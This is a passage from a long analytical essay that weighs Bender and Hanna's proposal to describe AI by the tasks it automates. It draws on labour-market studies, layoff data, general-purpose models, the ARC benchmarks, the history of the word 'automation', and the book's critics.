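Individual cases cannot show how common any of this is. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or little more than an hour a week. Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who did not use them, such as teachers who now check whether pupils used ChatGPT to write their homework.

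Hanna cited this study on the podcast as evidence against claims that AI benefits workers, and it supports her view that the tools were not replacing people outright. It gives less support to the claim that jobs get worse, because pay and hours did not change. However, a job can become duller or more hectic without any change in payroll records. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could do much less than they can now.

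The strongest evidence of lost jobs comes from the US. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. For example, if the number of young people in less exposed jobs had risen from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 89. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

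The gap has grown steadily, by about half a percentage point a month according to *Fortune* (2026). The rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies could also have contributed. But in the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline of 16% after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Brynjolfsson told *Fortune* that the pattern also held when he excluded the technology industry or accounted for remote work. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain. These findings make AI a likely cause, but payroll records don't show which tasks software took over from the missing junior employees, or whether it took over any.

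This result fits Bender and Hanna's remark that software can be just good enough to cut careers short. But it is also awkward for them, because in the 2025 version employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less, which is almost the opposite of "your job won't go, it will get worse". The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting people with it. This is a reason to ask Bender's first question, about what a company is automating, since people in two jobs can use the same chatbot and fare differently.

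Whether AI appears to reduce inequality among workers can depend on whether one measures output or pay. In an earlier study of about 5,000 customer service agents, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for the least experienced. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took such results as a sign that AI reduces inequality. Bender and Hanna replied that he was talking about inequality in output, while workers care about inequality in pay. The payroll data make their reply more convincing. If a tool makes each beginner a third more productive and the number of customer calls stays the same, a company needs only three beginners to do the work of four.

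Doing a task faster also need not lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because programmers also have to agree on what to build, test it and review each other's changes. By the formula used for the insurance clerk, if coding had become 2.8 times as fast and everything else had stayed the same, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had taken up about 36% of the work. This is a rough estimate, because the 180% is an upper figure and more activity is not the same as more useful code.

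The evidence here clearly supports Bender and Hanna's habit of asking exactly what a tool automates. Readers told that "AI nearly triples programmers' output" will expect mass layoffs or a flood of new software, but if they learn that "output" means the number of changes to code, they will ask who reviews those changes. Still, a 30% rise in releases is a large gain for an industry and would be hard to reconcile with the idea that these tools are mainly hype.

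### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, or only 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people whom US employers lay off or dismiss in a normal month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, which may overstate or understate AI's role.

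A company may blame AI for job cuts because investors like to hear that it is modernising, and may sell their shares if they hear that customers are leaving. Critics also call this AI washing. In October 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 cuts to its office staff in a memo that emphasised how transformative AI was. Within days its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and that the company had too many layers of management. Sophie Song, a researcher who works with Hanna and was a guest on the podcast, thinks Amazon cut staff so that its profits would look good while it spent heavily on expanding AI. If she is right, people did lose their jobs because of AI, although no software took over their work.

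New York requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025, the state added a checkbox to the notice form to identify layoffs due to "technological innovation or automation". Employers who tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices by early 2026, and that none had ticked the box.

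That does not prove that AI eliminated no jobs in New York. A company may fear bad publicity, or a lawyer may advise it not to put an uncertain cause on an official form. Some managers may believe that the software only made the remaining staff more productive. The form also would not record the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, since a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anybody off.

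The word "automation" on the form did not help much, because the form asks employers to name a technology and not the work it took over. Suppose a company with 400 customer service agents dismisses 100 of them and says that AI did it. Each agent used to answer 250 queries a month, so together they answered 100,000. To test the explanation, someone has to find out how many queries came in afterwards and who or what answered them:

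| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in a month | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Answered by agents | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Answered by software | 0 | 5,000 |
| Agents | 400 | 300 |

In this example the software did the work of 20 agents, and the other 80 lost their jobs because 20,000 fewer customers got in touch. If the number of queries had stayed at 100,000 and the software had answered 25,000 of them correctly, the company would be right to attribute all 100 job losses to automation. It would be wrong if contractors abroad had answered the 25,000, or if the company had cut its service and left them unanswered.

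Such records do not always settle the matter. Customers may have stopped writing because the chatbot was unhelpful, in which case the software also explains part of the fall in queries. But without these records, we have only the company's word. New York could collect most of the missing information by also asking which tasks the dismissed employees did and who or what does them now.

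## Do the categories still fit when one model does many tasks?

The most serious objection to Bender and Hanna's proposal is that one large language model can do many different tasks. It can write letters, transcribe calls, translate complaints and fix billing software. If employers had to say what now does the work of the people they dismissed, many could give the same answer for every task. Sorting software into five types then looks out of date, and "AI" starts to look like a fair name for a single system that does all these tasks.

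Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article is easy to criticize here because it describes the products sold as AI as separate, purpose-built systems. The same model now often both answers questions and translates, and people who notice this are not being misled by the label.

The website Keep the Future Human makes the usual distinction between narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a few and have to retrain for anything else, and general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks that nobody explicitly trained it to do.

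### What one request covers

Google's *Audio understanding*, a page of instructions for programmers, includes an example in which a single request to the model Gemini 3.8 Flash produces several outputs from one recording:

| Output | Type | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with times | Conversion | The recording |
| English translation | Conversion | A reader of both languages |
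| Who is speaking | Classification | The recording, and perhaps the speakers |
| Which language | Classification | Someone who recognises it |
| Emotion: happy, sad, angry or neutral | Classification | The speaker, who may not say |
| Short summary | Generation | The whole transcript, to find additions and omissions |

The request covers three of Bender and Hanna's five types, and a programmer could easily add the other two. A call centre could ask the same model to rank the customers it should ring back, which is recommendation. The call centre could also add a few lines of ordinary code to close the account of any caller labelled "angry". That is decision making, although the decision would come from the managers' rule, not the model.

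Each output needs a different check, so one accuracy figure for the whole request would not be much use. If each of the six were right 95% of the time, and mistakes in one did not affect the others, all six would be right together only about 74% of the time. AI Engineer (2026) describes a conference demonstration in which a presenter named Schaeff ran a similar request on an earlier Gemini model. The Japanese result missed what he meant to say, and nobody in the audience could confirm the Mandarin one. According to the write-up, a full screen of results "can look equally convincing" whether a transcription is right or wrong.

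Google's example also shows how a programmer can turn a general-purpose model into a narrow classifier. The request requires the model to choose one emotion from a fixed list of four for every stretch of speech. The model therefore has to label a frightened or bored speaker as happy, sad, angry or neutral. Whoever wrote the list built this error into the classification task.

The right settings for a model can also depend on the task. NVIDIA's page on Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, says users can choose how finely the model processes a picture, from 70 to 1,120 units. It recommends low values for sorting or captioning pictures and high values for reading small print. A warehouse that switched from sorting photos of parcels to reading their labels, but kept the low setting, would probably get poor results even though the model could read the labels at a higher one.

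Bender's description still fits part of the market. Google directs programmers who need live transcription to dedicated speech models, and Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* advertises products for that task alone. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list from November 2026, has separate entries for models that generate music or video and for models that control robots. But a specialised product may be a general-purpose model with further training rather than a separate system. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which helps robots reason about their surroundings, is purpose-built, as Bender says, but Google DeepMind (2026) built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on the same data plus examples of physical tasks.

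The company is also moving towards broader models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists text, audio, images, video and whole collections of code as inputs. Its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes that model as a step towards models that "create and edit anything from any input", beginning with video.

Agents are harder to place in any of the five types. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can, for example, change a file, run a program and read the error message. It repeats such steps until the job is finished. Generation describes each piece of text the model writes, but the user has handed over the whole job, including the choice of what to do next. Bender and Hanna's decision type covers only decisions about people. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions fit better because they include selecting an action and carrying it out.

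### Work that was supposed to need people

Bender and Hanna say that some of the work companies want to automate intrinsically requires human judgement, perception or creativity. The idea is old. In an 1843 letter that Bender quotes, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

According to *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, AI can now invent proofs that impress the best mathematician in the world. A new proof is strong evidence against Lovelace's rule as a general statement about computers. It also undermines the explanation that large language models only produce plausible imitations of text, because text that merely resembles a proof doesn't prove anything, and a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written down.

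Bender suggests that claims about reasoning arise when the people testing a model misinterpret what it does, which is to output likely next words. She adds that claims about what models can do extrapolate from a limited set of tests and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. It is fair to expect such a theory from anyone who says that models reason in general. The lack of one doesn't count against a particular proof, because readers can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

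The port still fits Bender and Hanna's conversion type, since the old program determines what the new one must do. But it took more than word-for-word substitution, because Zig leaves memory management largely to the programmer, while Rust has strict rules about which part of a program controls each piece of memory, so code often has to be restructured. If a human programmer had done this, most people would say it took judgement.

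Readers can check a proof line by line, and engineers can run the old and new versions of a converted program on the same inputs, so neither has to trust the model. Prison sentences and decisions about a child's care have no comparable check, so we can infer less about such work from a model's success in mathematics and coding.

Bender and Hanna's claim would be stronger if it rested on what people should hand over to machines rather than on what machines can do. Bender quotes Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, who accepted in 1976 that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks", because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. Improving the model would resolve this objection if the only concern were that computers make worse decisions, but not if the concern is that a defendant should be able to question the person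 who decides.

### The critics' case

*"The AI Con" Con*, a review of Bender and Hanna's book, argues that the book describes AI as it was in 2020 and notes that they admit to not using the technology. Someone can show that police misuse face recognition without running a face search, but an author who writes that chatbots have few uses needs to know what chatbots can do, and this knowledge goes out of date within months.

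Bender and Hanna call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete" and infer its limits from the fact that it predicts words. The reviewer's best objection is that they ignore reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that succeed, and that a process aimed at one result can produce abilities useful for others. Evolution, for instance, shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people can do calculus.

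The reviewer also wrote that AI was held back from general employment at the time because it could not act in the physical world, really use a mouse or do long tasks, but expected rapid progress on all three. Google DeepMind's list of models now includes one for operating a computer and several for robots, so an argument that relies on AI being unable to use a mouse or act in the physical world needs rechecking.

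Other complaints concern how Bender and Hanna weigh evidence. They describe a failed attempt to use language models for research, which shows no more about the technology's future than early crashes showed about the future of aeroplanes. They list the risks of chatbots in medicine and therapy but not the benefits, and the reviewer replies that "Sober analysis requires comparisons, not just a catalogue of grievances." Jerry Lawson makes a milder version of this complaint in *Book Review* (2025), published in LLRX, a web journal on law and technology. He credits the book with identifying real problems, including energy use and the loss of in-person mentoring, but finds it falls short of an objective analysis.

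The reviewer is right to ask for comparisons, which fit Bender and Hanna's own method. A hospital, for example, cannot judge a transcription program without knowing how many mistakes its typists make. The reviewer's claim that AI cannot both replace writers and produce useless text is less convincing, because an employer may accept a bad substitute.

The reviews show that the book underestimates what AI can do, but they do less to weaken the recommendation to name the task. Even Wilson, who admires the book, calls the field's technical progress remarkable, but he still wants names that describe what each product does.

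### What "generalization" can mean

Bender's article separates three things that researchers mean when they say a system or method generalizes:

- It works on new examples. A spam filter that has learned from last year's email also catches this year's.
- The same method works for different tasks after separate training. A programmer can use one kind of neural network to sort X-rays and another copy of it to sort bird songs, but neither copy can do the other's job.
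- It learns as flexibly as a person does. Bender calls this meaning "far more problematic", because researchers who pursue it may treat a large dataset or a long list of tests as evidence of general ability, and may assume that data can represent everything people experience.

Today's general-purpose models don't fit any of the three categories well. Unlike the X-ray network, Gemini 3.8 Flash can switch from transcription to translation when a user changes the request, without new training. But this does not show that it learns as flexibly as a person. The property that matters for the objection is that one trained system does many tasks, and Bender's list does not include it.

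Her source for the distinction, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), does include it. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is too vague a goal for the field. It collects eight meanings of "generality" from earlier research. One is the variety of tasks a system performs. Others are the variety of data it handles, the variety of goals, and whether it can accept problems stated in a general language, an idea from 1965 that resembles prompting a chatbot today. The paper also distinguishes a system that developers could train for any task from one that already performs many tasks.

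Once these meanings are separated, we can accept much of the critics' argument, but not all of it. Current models are general in that they handle many kinds of tasks, data and requests. Another of the eight meanings is doing as well on tasks or data that were not in their training, and whether current models do so is a separate question. A salesperson who calls a model "general" has usually shown that it can do a variety of tasks, and hopes the buyer will assume it is general in the other senses too.

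### Tests that claim to cover everything

Developers often try to show general ability by comparing models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Before ChatGPT existed, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible AI, although these tests do not measure general ability. The objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name promises. The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms of odd selections, he opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

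Two of these benchmarks are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. A high score on SuperGLUE shows that a system does well on those eight tasks, but no set of chosen tasks, however large, amounts to "understanding language". Raji, Bender and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing as well, such as examining a system's errors and looking for inputs that make it fail.

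Average scores can also mislead buyers. Suppose model A scores 90 on four parts of a benchmark and 40 on the fifth, translation from minority languages, for an average of 80. Model B scores 78 on every part. A ranks higher, but an asylum court that needs such translation should choose B. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research that makes a similar point about "holistic" benchmarks, which tend to be collections of unrelated tests. Each part may measure its own task well and still not match what users need.

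GeekWire, in its write-up of a podcast with Bender and Hanna, suggests asking whether a benchmark truly models the task being automated. A new mathematical proof easily meets this standard because it is the work itself. Criticizing benchmarks is therefore no longer a strong answer to the claim that AI can do hard things. The criticism still applies when people infer from those successes that AI can do tasks nobody has tried it on, as vendors often do.

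### A product with no stated scope

Engineers test a lift against its stated purpose. If it is rated for 630 kilograms, they can load it beyond that limit and see whether the brakes hold. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that standard engineering can evaluate systems with specific applications, but that nobody can properly test undefined systems such as AGI for safety (abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but their argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

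As a rough illustration, if people use a model for 30 tasks, in 20 languages and 10 settings such as clinics and schools, there are 6,000 combinations to test. At 200 test cases for each, the developer would need 1.2 million cases, and many would need an expert to judge the answer. The developer would have to repeat the tests for the next version of the model.

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that their argument supports testing each use of a general-purpose model but doesn't show that such a model can never be safe to use. A clinic can test a model on transcribing its own patients' speech, just as a hospital checks that a nurse can do a nurse's work without testing her on everything else. The comparison is imperfect because an employer knows roughly which abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain a drug's side effects can nearly always count the tablets. Experience with people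 gives little guidance about software such as Whisper, which can transcribe speech accurately and then add a sentence that nobody said.

Testing each use separately also shifts work from a model's developer to its users. The developer of a general-purpose model can sell it without deciding what it is for, and thousands of clinics, schools and shops then have to find out whether it suits them. Many will lack the staff. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", by analogy with the programmer's "technical debt", a shortcut that creates more work later. They define it as relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody has to make.

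The purchaser must also make sure that staff stick to the use it tested. A clinic may approve a chatbot for transcription, but a tired doctor may then ask it about a dose. A dedicated transcription program can't answer such a question, but with a general-purpose model the clinic has to build that limit itself, for example by giving doctors a screen that accepts recordings and returns only transcripts.

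### Types of use

The five types still describe kinds of use, but they no longer describe kinds of system. A task depends on where people use a system and what they do with its output. If a researcher runs Google's example on a recording of a stage play, the emotion labels are a harmless attempt at classification, but if a manager runs it on a staff meeting in Europe, they probably fall under the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions. The model and the request are the same in both cases, so no one could tell them apart from a description of the software alone.

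Bender seemed to accept this when she told the podcast's hosts that automation has legitimate uses and that one must judge them "case by case". But she also said that generative AI applications fail her test. She came closest to approving dialogue for video game characters, which doesn't need to be factual, though she worried that the characters might be bigots. Rejecting generative applications as a group treats "generation" as a kind of system. If Bender judged case by case, she would assess a program converted from C to Rust by comparing it with the original, and would not reject it just because a generative model wrote it.

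The names Bender and Hanna suggest for chatbots have the same weakness. "Text extruding machine" describes how the output is produced, not what it is for, so it applies equally to a translated letter, a proof and an invented reference. "Automated transcription" is a better name because it identifies a task, but it can name only a product or a use. Gemini has no equally specific name, and "general-purpose model" is probably the most accurate one available.

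A description by use can miss faults that belong to the model and appear in every product built on it. Suppose a hospital has ten programs from ten vendors for tasks such as transcription, letters and appointments, and seven of them send their requests to the same model. If the model's maker replaces it with a new version, seven tasks may change at once, but an inventory sorted by task would not show that they are connected. Google DeepMind's page on Gemini Robotics ER 2 lists the model that ER 2 comes from under "Model dependencies". A hospital could similarly record, for each task, the model behind the product, the model's version and the date of the last test.

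## Is "automation" a clearer word than "AI"?

Bender and Hanna distrust the term "AI" partly because it has helped to sell things since 1955. "Automation" is only about nine years older and has also been used to sell things, a history the labour historian Jason Resnikoff tells in *Labor's End* (2021). According to Chris Tilly's review of the book, *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (Catalyst, 2022), Resnikoff traces the word to D. S. Harder, Ford's vice president of production, in 1946.

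Engineers first used the word "automation" narrowly. In 1948 the trade magazine *American Machinist* described automation at Ford as the use of mechanical devices to move parts into and out of machines, turn the parts and remove scrap, in time with the rest of production. John Diebold gave the word a much wider meaning in his 1952 book *Automation*, subtitled "The Advent of the Automatic Factory". Over the next two decades, presidents, union leaders and sociologists came to expect the end of manual work.

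### What managers called automation

Resnikoff argues in *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, published in New Labor Forum, that the changes managers called automation led to faster and worse work as often as they replaced people with machines. For example, employers brought in computers to save money on clerks, but they replaced skilled secretaries with large numbers of badly paid women who punched data into cards, and ended up with more clerical workers in duller jobs. In meatpacking, the union let a company "automate" in return for somewhat better pensions and the right to transfer, and the company brought in power tools.

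The word "automation" also made it harder to object. At a 1957 meeting of officials from ten of the largest US unions, Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers of America worried that the public would see unions as "weepers", and advised them to acknowledge automation's benefits as well as its problems. In Jacobin's *The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers* (2023), Resnikoff calls automation "more ideology than technology" and says managers used it as cover for breaking unions.

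Tilly, a professor at UCLA, admires the book but thinks Resnikoff pays too little attention to real gains in productivity. He calculates that inflation-adjusted output per US manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and more than doubled again by 1997. He attributes some of this growth to making people work faster and to a shift towards products such as microchips, but most of it to better technology. Over the same fifty years, machines took over a great deal of work, but the number of factory workers rose from about 14 million to about 17 million, contrary to the prediction that factory jobs would vanish.

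The word "automation" can cover both men's points. Suppose a meat cutter spends six minutes on each carcass, two of them sawing, so she handles 10 an hour. A power saw halves the sawing time, so she could handle 12 an hour with the same effort. If the company sets the line at 15, she has four minutes for each carcass instead of the five she needs. The saw accounts for two of the five extra carcasses and the faster line for the other three, but a manager can truthfully report that output rose by 50% after the plant automated.

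"Automation" can therefore mislead in the same way as "AI", by crediting a machine with what people did. Bender and Hanna ask what exactly a company is automating, which reveals the error, because the answer in the example is "half of the sawing time". The verb "automate" is a little clearer than "AI" because it takes an object. If a company says "We have automated", readers are likely to ask what it automated, whereas "We use AI" sounds complete. The noun "automation" needs no object, so "Automation is coming for office jobs" names no task or employer and is as uninformative as the same sentence about AI. Resnikoff thinks "AI" has in practice become a synonym for "automation", with much the same unwarranted claims attached. If so, replacing one noun with the other achieves nothing.

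### The AI effect

People who work on AI have long complained about critics who refuse to use the term. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". Researchers call this habit the AI effect. Route planning, for example, began as AI research in the 1960s, but hardly anyone thinks of it as AI when a phone does it.

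If Bender and Hanna are doing the same thing, "automation" is just their name for AI that works. But it can be reasonable to change your mind after a machine succeeds. Many people assumed that beating the world chess champion would take something like human insight. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 200 million positions a second. People who then concluded that a machine can play excellent chess without being able to do much else had learned something true about chess. They would have been making excuses only if they had set another test, promised to be impressed by a machine that passed it, and then broken that promise too.

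Bender has not changed her standard for intelligence in this way, because she never set one based on performance. Her rule with Inie, that even flawless performance does not make a system intelligent, applied to calculators before it applied to chatbots. But this also means that no result could ever count against the rule. The claim that some work intrinsically requires human judgement or creativity can be tested, because it implies limits on what machines can do. Software has now found new mathematical proofs, and a critic who responded that proving theorems never took creativity would be a good example of the AI effect.

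Most people also no longer follow the habit of dropping the label "AI" once software works, known as the AI effect. Since the 2010s, sellers have done the reverse, attaching "AI" to spam filters and transcription software that had worked for years under plainer names. A buyer learns nothing about the software from either practice.

### Chollet's distinction

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed a way to keep both words. In his view, skill at a fixed task is automation, however great the skill, and intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Developers can produce skill at chess by writing rules or supplying millions of games, so a program's skill is little evidence of whether it could learn anything else. A person's skill is better evidence, because people have to use general abilities to learn chess, so it can be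 fair to admire a chess champion's mind and not a chess program's.

Chollet turned the idea into a formula. Leaving out the weights that he gives to different tasks and ways of training, a system's intelligence is the average, over a stated range of tasks, of

GD / (P + E)

He measures all three quantities against the shortest possible program that solves the task. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of that program that the training examples do not reveal. P, for priors, is the share that the developers built in. E, for experience, is the share that the system picked up from the examples. Suppose two programs learn a new card game and play it equally well, one after five games and the other after five million:

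| | Built in (P) | Learned from examples (E) | Not in the examples (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five games | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Five million games | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

They would get the same mark on a test of skill, but by this measure the first program is 18 times as intelligent. Nobody can calculate the measure for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. So Chollet also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

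### The ARC tests in 2026

For years the ARC-AGI puzzles were easy for people and hard for software, but that has changed quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of 24% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in the 2025 contest, and the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The contest software ran offline on puzzles that the organisers had kept hidden.

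The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets a model keep only notes that it writes for itself. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. These are the scores that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal give:

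| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect, which OpenAI had found in July with an earlier model. One setting kept the model's reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. The score measures the model together with its memory software, so a claim about "Astra" alone is as incomplete as an accuracy figure for face recognition that leaves out the size of the database.

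Chollet's definition requires efficiency as well as success, and the models are now efficient too, at least during the game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. "Automation of a fixed task" also describes the way the models learn poorly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a contest entry built on an open-source model learns. The agent tries a short series of moves, writes the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out into files, and consults the files as it plays. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours.

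The count of actions starts when the game does, though, and leaves out everything a model learned in training. In Chollet's formula, any training that helps with the games belongs in E, but nobody knows how much of it does. The count for people also leaves out their childhoods. So the results show that current models learn unfamiliar games quickly, but not how much earlier data this required.

The foundation behind the ARC tests has changed the target twice and is working on ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. This differs slightly from the AI effect because Chollet said in December 2024 what would make him stop making new tests. He will consider artificial general intelligence to have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. According to Faisal, the next version will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. Ordinary people don't find that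 easy, so the new test may no longer fit Chollet's rule.

### Can anyone measure intelligence?

Bender would reject the project from the start. She calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept "based on race science" and on the belief that a single number can represent a person's mental abilities. She cites Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which describes how scientists measured skulls and later gave intelligence tests to rank races and classes. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company boasts that its chatbot has the IQ of a genius.

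This objection is weaker against Chollet. His measure is defined, applies only to a stated range of tasks, and ranks software. Renaming it "learning efficiency" would not change any result above. Bender could still say that it doesn't deserve the name "intelligence", and that a company will use the name to suggest good general judgement. She would have a point, since learning a puzzle game in few moves is no evidence that a program should decide who gets a loan.

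The task view still needs something like Chollet's measure. Suppose a call centre tests two programs on billing queries and each answers 95% correctly. The company then changes its prices. One program handles the new queries after staff correct 20 answers, and the other needs 5,000. A test on the old task cannot reveal this difference, which will mean more work for staff every time the business changes. A buyer can ask how many corrected examples a program needs when the task changes, without using the word "intelligence".

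### Critics who want a wider view

Some of AI's critics think naming tasks doesn't go far enough. Ali Alkhatib, who objects to technical definitions, defines AI in a 2024 essay as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards central powers. Unlike the usual definitions, his would count Australia's Robodebt scheme as AI, although its calculation was a simple division, and would probably exclude a program that calculates the shape of a protein.

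That makes it useless for choosing transcription software, but it points to the combined effect of several programs, which a list of tasks can miss. A benefits office might use four programs to check application forms, flag possible fraud, book appointments and answer questions. Each passes a fair test. Then the fraud program wrongly flags a woman's claim. The booking program doesn't offer appointments to people whose claims are flagged, and the chatbot can only tell her that her claim is under review. All four programs are working as specified, but she can no longer reach an official. Someone who asked Bender's question about recourse for each program separately might never notice this problem.

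In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), Lucy Suchman asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even as they argue about its effects. She argues that every debate about whether AI is dangerous or biased assumes this thing exists, so critics help to keep the idea stable, which attracts more investment. She wants them to examine particular techniques, where people use them and with what results. Bender and Hanna give similar advice, but Suchman's criticism also applies to them, since their book is called *The AI Con* and seven headings in Bender's encyclopedia article begin "AI is". People can just as easily treat "automation" as a single thing, as they did in the 1950s.

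The sharpest disagreement comes from Blix and Glimmer, who are on the same side. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines hype as the claim that a tool can do something it can't. Disproving that claim therefore settles a technical point, and they think the main problems would remain if all the hype disappeared. One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to look for social media posts by foreigners whose visas it might cancel. The programme will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, mistakes help, because anyone might be next. They infer this aim, and an accuracy test could neither confirm nor refute it. Bender at least raises the issue of aims by asking who is automating a task and why.

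Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages is easier to check. They agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of mass replacement are advertising, but point out that it is aimed at employers and investors. To workers, the predictions are a threat, which can lower their pay even if the software does worse work than they do. Suppose a paralegal does work worth $50 an hour to a law firm that pays her $35, which leaves the firm $15. A program's work is worth only $30 an hour, but the program costs $5, which leaves $25. The firm gains by switching unless she accepts $25 an hour.

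Exaggeration makes her position worse still. If a salesperson convinces the firm that the program's work is worth $45, the program appears to leave the firm $40, and she would have to accept $10 to compete. Exposing the exaggeration would then be worth $15 an hour to her, which is a good reason to do it. But she would still be $10 an hour worse off than before, because of what the program really can do. Blix and Glimmer are right that critics who only debunk have no answer to that loss, which grows as the software improves. They admit they don't know which words would serve workers better. Their suggestions, such as "Techno-Taylorism" (after Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch), convey what is at stake, but a union negotiating over a particular program would still have to find out what it does.

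### Large models as social technology

Another proposal avoids both "intelligence" and "automation". In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large models are "cultural and social technologies". They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that many others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model condenses a huge amount of text and pictures in a similar way, and gives people a new way to draw on it.

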